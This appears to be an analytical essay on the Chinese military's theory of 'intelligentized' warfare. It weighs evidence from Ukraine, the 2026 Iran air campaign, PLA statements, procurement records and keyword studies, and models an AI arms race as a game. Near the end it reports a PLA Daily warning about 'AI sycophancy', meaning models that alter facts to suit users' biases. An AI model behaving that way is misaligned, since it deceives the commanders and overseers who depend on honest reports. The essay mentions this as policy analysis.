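An enemy will also try to mislead the machines. A *PLA Daily* article of 7 May 2020 warns that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when someone feeds them "toxic data", and that attacks on an opponent's systems are a normal part of war. It adds that several AI systems on one battlefield can conflict and cause accidents. Liu Shucai had argued in 2018 that the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders act, would persist for such reasons. *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), from June 2026, cautions commanders against treating precision as an absolute.

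Foreign writers have reached similar conclusions. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine, Tangredi (2021) argues that commercial AI often cannot cope with deceptive data, and that today's contest of information and deception does not differ in kind from those of the past. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* ("On the transformation of Chinese Communist wargaming"), a 2026 article in the Taiwanese navy's journal, treats interference with the PLA's AI as a means of defence. It also recommends "mission command", in which commanders set a goal and let subordinates decide how to achieve it.

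PLA optimists expect networks to sort truth from falsehood. Yang describes a system that "almost" lifts the fog of war by checking each report against several others. This works against one false report, but not if the software that does the checking was trained on poisoned data.

A better reply is that deception has become a contest between algorithms. According to Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese publications, a *People's Daily Online* article of 1 January 2026 argues along these lines. The article recommends rapid changes of radio frequency, spare communication links and AI-generated decoys, and holds that algorithms are becoming decisive in electronic warfare. It does not say that the fog of war will lift, since each side would be using AI to create more of it.

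Cheap decoys can offset improvements in the software that identifies targets. Suppose an army has 100 real vehicles and 900 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies each object correctly 90% of the time. The software marks 90 real vehicles as targets, but it also marks 90 decoys, so half of the strikes are wasted. At 99% accuracy, it marks 99 real vehicles and only nine decoys. If the defender then puts out ten times as many decoys, or 9,000, the software marks 90 of them, and almost half of the strikes are wasted again.

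In a January 2026 RAND article, translated into Chinese as *美媒:AI如何重塑未来战争* ("US media: how AI will reshape future war"), Burdette expects AI to help one side find targets and the other coordinate decoys. Burdette thinks the advantage will go to the side that makes better use of scale, in sensors or in deception, rather than the side with more advanced sensors. If so, AI would be important to both sides, and quantity would be no less important than before.

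### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests the scheme better than the American campaigns in the PLA's textbooks, because it has lasted for years and neither side has been able to overwhelm the other. Puranen and Kukkola write that before 2022 many Russian theorists expected information superiority to decide future wars, with armed struggle playing a smaller part. The invasion weakened that theory and turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars.

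Production figures suggest that war still depends on energy. In June 2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Russia produced as much ammunition in three months as the whole alliance did in a year. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, roughly three times as many as in 2024. A pilot steers these drones by live video, usually into the target, so they are also a form of ammunition.

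The success rate of drones in Ukraine points to the importance of information. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (February 2025), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimates that drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage to and destruction of Russian equipment. Yet 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, was one of the main reasons.

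AI can guide a drone through the last part of its flight without a link to the pilot. The pilot chooses a target, and software on the drone then follows it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 100 drones would score 75 hits instead of 15, and Ukraine would need 500 ordinary drones for the same result.

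This is the best evidence from the war that intelligence can matter more than quantity, but the gain is limited. If 75% of a force's drones already hit their targets, better guidance can increase its hits by at most a third, whereas its factories can keep adding drones. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, of the PLA's National Defense University, expect both intelligence and quantity to matter more. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* ("As many countries act, are unmanned forces on the rise?"), they predict that large numbers of cheap drones will saturate advanced defences and that contests between algorithms will become more prominent.

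Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's signals and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre contains no AI, but it solves much the same problem, which is that jamming cuts the drone's connection to its pilot. A cable would not have made up for a shortage of skilled pilots or good decisions. The scarce factor in that part of the fight was therefore information, and AI was one way to make up for the lack of it. Across the front as a whole, the scarce factor was energy, in the form of shells and drones.

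### The air campaign against Iran

American planners used AI in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, and Chinese commentators took this as support for intelligentization. The *South China Morning Post* reported in April on a military commentary that described AI as having "strategic value" and its adoption by the PLA as inevitable. *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's report.

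The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, claims that in January and February 2026 military planning moved away from human decision cycles and towards "autonomous algorithmic kill chains". It cites a strategy that the US Department of War issued on 9 January to speed up the use of AI. The strategy is good evidence of what the department wants, but much weaker evidence that algorithms, rather than officers, made the decisions in a particular campaign.

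The use of AI in planning also does not show that planning was the bottleneck. It could well be the bottleneck at the start of an air campaign, when the attacker has full stocks of munitions and must find, check and assign many targets at once. In the theory's terms, intelligence would then be the scarce factor. As the campaign goes on and stocks fall, the supply of munitions becomes more likely to limit the pace of strikes. The best evidence would be a record of whether a shortage of approved targets or a shortage of weapons delayed strikes.

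The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 provides clearer evidence about the defence against Iranian missiles. CNN reported that July, in *US used about a quarter of its high-end missile interceptors in Israel-Iran war*, that American forces had fired between 100 and 150 interceptors from their THAAD missile defence system during the 12 days of fighting. Software can help a battery choose which missiles to engage, but it cannot replace the interceptors, so energy was the scarce factor. It was probably scarce again in 2026 wherever the defenders faced large numbers of missiles. For the American strikes, the scarce factor was most likely intelligence at first and energy later, though this is an inference from how air campaigns work. The United States was also far stronger than Iran, which makes it hard to credit the result to any single factor.

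### A new form of war or a later stage

Puranen and Kukkola compare wars to scientific experiments, which either support the prevailing idea of warfare or produce results that it cannot explain. The comparison works only if proponents say beforehand what they expect to see.

In *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to learn war from war in the intelligent age"), Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei (2026) argue that speed wins in every form of war but means something different in each. In mechanized war it is mainly the speed of troops and weapons, and in informatized war it is mainly the speed at which the whole combat system runs. They say both are now close to their physical limits, so in intelligentized war, as Sheng and colleagues also argue, the side that learns faster gains the advantage. This idea is easier to test than the one in Yuan's 2016 newspaper article, which Jia and Wang criticise for inferring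 from AlphaGo's success that a revolution in command was coming.

As evidence, Yuan and colleagues point to recent wars in which each side repeatedly defeated the other's drones or drone defences, and the other then upgraded them. Such rapid cycles are not new. British and German scientists went through several in the Second World War, as each side jammed the other's radio navigation and radar. It would be new for machines to do the learning. Yuan and colleagues imagine a future war in which an aircraft fights an enemy and, within minutes, sends what it has learned to aircraft in combat elsewhere, which then adjust their tactics.

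Settling the question would take a war between two armies with similar weapons, sensors and stocks, in which only one side's machines revise their own tactics between engagements. If that side's advantage kept growing, its equipment, organisation and operations would all have changed, as the 2019 test requires, and intelligence would have decided the outcome. If the advantage disappeared whenever jamming cut the network, AI would be improving an informatized force, as Jia and Wang argue.

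Yuan and colleagues also want individual platforms to keep learning on their own when communications fail. If these isolated platforms kept improving and defeated an enemy whose network still worked, the result would be very hard to call informatized war.

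## How far the theory guides the Chinese military

The PLA has to choose weapons, train officers and organise units years before a war could show which factor leads. Its leaders may use the three-stage theory to guide those choices, or they may treat it as a goal that their units cannot yet meet. Officers may also repeat its terms mainly because their superiors use them. Each of these could be true of some people in the PLA, but each should produce different evidence. If the theory guides decisions, it should affect purchases, organisation and training in ways that ordinary military needs would not explain. If it is a goal, it should come with distant deadlines and complaints about obstacles. If officers are mainly copying their superiors, the terms should spread soon after a leader's speech and little else should change.

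### Official statements since 2017

In October 2017 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the armed forces, brought the idea into the Party's most authoritative kind of document. In *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress*, Xi (2017) told the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization (军事智能化). He also set 2020 as the date for basically completing mechanization, so the PLA was to start on AI before it had finished replacing its old vehicles and guns. The armed forces were to be basically modernized by 2035 and world-class by mid-century.

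In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, but admitted that the PLA had not completed mechanization, urgently needed more informatization and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. This suggests that the theory is much more an aspiration than a description of current practice.

At the 2022 congress, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it, according to the translation in China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress*. The phrase covers both kinds of war without ranking them. Xi also asked for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and smart technologies, which means pursuing all three at once. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* gives more weight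 to another passage, on unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. That passage was much more specific than anything in the white paper, and it matched a large effort already under way to train drone pilots.

The latest statement came on 30 July 2026, when Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system" (逐步构建智能化军事体系 in Xinhua's Chinese report). The phrase describes the force that China is to build, not the age of warfare the world has entered. Xi set no date for building it, although he held the PLA to its 2027 goals in the same speech. He also called combat capability the test of modernization,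 which would give officers grounds to reject an AI system that did not help them fight.

Ten days later, a defence ministry spokesman repeated the phrase about gradually building an intelligent military system, according to RT en Español's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026). We can learn little from this, because a ministry would repeat the phrase whether it was only a slogan or described a funded programme.

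None of these statements contains the formula in which energy, then information, then intelligence leads. They commit the PLA to using AI, but it could do that even if Jia and Wang are right that AI only improves informatized warfare.

### The new glossary and the textbooks

In late November 2026 the PLA was issuing a new edition of 军语, its official glossary of military terms, to the whole force. Officers are supposed to use these terms in exercises and orders, so the choice of words matters more in the glossary than in a newspaper essay. According to a *PLA Daily* report dated 29 November, over 80% of the content differs from the 2011 edition.

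The new entries include "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" and "bionic robot technology". There are new categories for the military space force, the cyberspace force and the information support force, which Xi created in 2024. Terms containing "information" appear across operations, political work and logistics, and the newspaper describes them as the outline of an army that is becoming informatized. An expert at the Academy of Military Science who helped compile the glossary said it meets the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions" (信息化条件).

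The newspaper does not mention intelligentized warfare. It names only a handful of entries, so the glossary may still define the term. But a compiler who thought the PLA had officially moved on to a new form of war would probably not describe the future as informatized. Five days earlier, the same newspaper had printed Zhang and Meng's article, which treats intelligentized war as a separate form of war. The most likely explanation is that theorists can write as if the third stage has begun, while the people who standardize the PLA's language still work from the second. Or the compiler may just have used a stock phrase, since officers had talked of informatized conditions for many years.

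Even a definition would not prove that the theory guides operations, because some entries are meant to teach political doctrine. The compilers added more than 30 core concepts from Xi's military thought, including "the Party's goal of building a strong army in the new era".

The best textual evidence that the theory is a working guide is an older book, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University. The academy's 2013 text of the same name is a different book. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marks a decisive turn in doctrine. Officers who study it will learn to expect such a war. But "codifying" is a strong word, because a textbook about the future does not give a brigade instructions for fighting next year, and the glossary's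 compiler was still using the older language six years later.

### A major general's case for cognitive warfare

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on two articles about AI in *China Military Science*, the academy's journal. One is by the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, a college for communications technology and the command of ground forces. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, gives the general's name in Cyrillic as Чжу Сяоцянь, probably Zhu Xiaoqian.

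Zhu argues that advanced combat power will be based on cognitive warfare rather than the traditional physical domain. Zhu says the PLA should work with machines to get ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. It would first have to collect enormous amounts of combat data and analyse them quickly enough to show the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfolded.

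Zhu wants algorithms to find the best plan, which goes further than much PLA writing. Zhang and Meng advise commanders to settle for a satisfactory plan because the best one keeps changing. The other article, by scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is also more cautious. They want software to help commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

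Zhu's recommendations on weapons fit the theory less well. The general wants China to concentrate on breakthroughs in supersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, and says that fairly small investments could bring relatively large strategic advantages. The first two deliver destructive energy very fast or very far. An officer who believed that the physical domain had become secondary might be expected to spend the money elsewhere. Zhu could answer that the missiles are meant to deter, and so act on the enemy's mind, but by that reasoning older deterrents such as medieval castles were also cognitive weapons.

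InternetUA's other account, which credits Bloomberg, reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. This is some evidence that the interest in AI goes beyond words. It also shows that the laboratories are far from the technological self-reliance that Zhu counts as an advantage.

### What analysts have counted

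Most foreign studies of intelligentization rely on what Chinese officers write. Kania's 2017 report found that PLA strategists formed their early ideas about AI partly by watching American programmes. In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (2021), Kania describes how AI then grew from an initial concern into a core priority for PLA leaders, scientists and strategists, and expects the PLA to use it differently from the United States. Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organisation, used similar material in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), which they called a preliminary analysis. Puranen and Kukkola added a comparison with Russia in December 2025. These studies broadly agree that the PLA takes the idea seriously, but they draw on the same community of writers, so they are not independent of one another.

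Purchases are better evidence because they cost money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied them since 2021. In that year's *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020, or about one in 190. They estimated that the PLA spent over $1.6 billion a year on AI. Buyers mostly wanted it for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. Sheng and colleagues would place these uses in their first phase, empowerment, because they are separate tasks within an existing force.

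These records are now dated, but later ones show continued buying. A study listed on CSET's *In The News* page uses 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Comparing that figure with the earlier 343 does not give a growth rate, because the two studies cover periods of different length and different kinds of record.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines requests in which PLA units describe what they would like suppliers to build. The units ask for AI in every domain of war. Some want software that uses public data to support strategic decisions, others want help with tactical decisions such as choosing targets, and many want to generate and combine more data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. These requests closely match the argument that processing has become the bottleneck, but an army that had never heard of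 the three stages would make the same requests if it had only watched what other armies were buying.

The PLA has used at least one such system in an exercise. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state arms company Norinco. In the exercise, the system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans, passed firing information to the weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. Software did much of the work that Sheng and colleagues call the bottleneck. But an exercise with a manufacturer's new product does not show how many brigades have it, or how it copes with an enemy who jams the drones.

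Chinese specialists have also had doubts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and other defence experts, who worried about poor military data, sensors, communications networks and testing. Hsieh, writing in Taiwan in 2020, similarly judged that the PLA was still observing, exploring and experimenting. Improvements in AI may have reduced some of these obstacles since then, but a better model does not by itself provide combat data or a network that survives jamming. Most of the complaints concern the information stage, and an army that has not finished building its networks will find it hard to add intelligence to them.

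By 2026 the emphasis had moved to bringing AI into the military. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), finds that the PLA regards integrating AI into its operations as the key to intelligentization, and intelligentization as essential to its short-, medium- and long-term goals. The most ambitious of these goals is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century.

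### Who makes the decision

The theory's boldest prediction is that commanders will withdraw from individual decisions, so the PLA's treatment of command is a good place to look for its influence. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of Chinese keywords. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Those stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 to 153, or from about 47 to about 61 per thousand articles on AI.

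Keyword counts show how often a newspaper uses certain wording, and Lim claims no more than that. Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official permission, so the counts show the position the military has committed itself to, not what officers privately think. Officially, the military accepts the part of the theory in which machines process information but rejects the part in which people leave the decision loop. Zhu's call to automate decisions in real time is therefore hard to reconcile with what the newspaper has printed for eight years.

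Lim thinks that politics may push the PLA further towards machines than its newspaper admits. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim reads the purges as distrust of human commanders, and the turn to AI as a hope that machines will make up for their shortcomings. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, likewise suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around possible disloyalty.

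If they are right, the PLA could automate command for reasons unrelated to which factor wins wars, and the theory would supply a respectable justification. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since Xi has given no such reason in public. Software may also be a poor solution to the problem. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a *PLA Daily* warning about models that alter the facts to suit their users' biases. Such a model would not help a leader who cannot get honest reports from generals.

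### Overtaking on the bend

The theory appeals to a military that is behind, because a new form of war would reduce the value of much of what the leader owns and let both sides start more nearly level. If existing ways of fighting were only being improved, the follower would have to match the leader ship by ship. The leader may also be slower to change, because it has more invested in the old equipment and more officers whose careers depend on it. Chinese writers call passing a leader during such a change 弯道超车, "overtaking on the bend".

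The British battleship *Dreadnought* shows both the appeal and the weakness of the argument. When it entered service in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet, and gave Germany a chance to compete in the new type. Germany did compete, but Britain still had more of the new ships in 1914 because it could build them faster. A change in technology helps the follower only if the leader's old strengths do not carry over, and American strengths in chips, software and combat experience carry over to AI rather well.

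However, an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, of Xi's 2022 speech argues that an army can fight in innovative ways even when only a small part of it has the most advanced equipment. On this view, the PLA's unfinished mechanization matters less than what its best units do with AI.

Official policy allows less scope for leaping ahead than the slogan suggests. Integrated development requires the PLA to finish the earlier stages while it starts the next, which is expensive and saves little time. Officers who want money for AI also have a motive to make the argument, because announcing a new age of warfare attracts funding more easily than promising a faster targeting process. This is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, but not to dismiss it.

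### What outsiders may infer about an AI race

The *PLA Daily* itself warned in 2020 that rivals in military AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The scores in the table are invented to illustrate this. In each cell, the first number is China's result and the second is America's, and higher numbers are better.

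| | America holds back | America presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China presses ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If America holds back, China gets 4 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. If America presses ahead, China gets 2 by pressing ahead and 1 by holding back. Pressing ahead is better for China in both cases, and the same is true for America, so both press ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The three-stage scheme supports these scores, because a side that lacked the leading factor would lose. Because neither side's decision depends on what it thinks the other will do, reassurances would change nothing without an agreement that each could check.

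The scores change if hastily deployed AI endangers its owner through poisoned data, accidents or flattering advice. Suppose pressing ahead alone is then worth only 3, and holding back together is worth 4. China now does best by doing whatever America does. If China thinks America will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. The outcome now depends on what each side believes about the other, and people form those beliefs partly from newspaper articles.

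A signed article is good evidence that the PLA permits an argument, and sometimes that an influential person makes it. For example, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote a January 2025 *PLA Daily* article on war and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). According to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, Hu is a former major general who was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed his military award. Hu's views deserve more attention than an unknown lecturer's, but they are not evidence of what the PLA has bought or ordered its units to do.

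The articles are also partly a response to foreign armies. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that PLA commentary on America's wartime use of AI increased that spring. American analysts read such commentary for signs of Chinese intentions, and Hsieh concluded from earlier PLA writing that Taiwan should build an intelligentized force too. Each side can thus mistake the other's reaction for an independent plan. An American official who takes a professor's forecast for a procurement decision will set *p* too low, and may press ahead in a game where holding back was the better choice.

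Contracts, exercises and organisational changes are safer evidence of how far the theory guides the PLA, though they appear later and many are kept secret. Nouwens suggests also watching civilian decision-making software, because its successful use in China would indicate how soon a military version might follow. Nouwens also expects AI-enabled command to make escalation more likely, because outsiders would no longer understand how the PLA makes its decisions or what data it bases them on.
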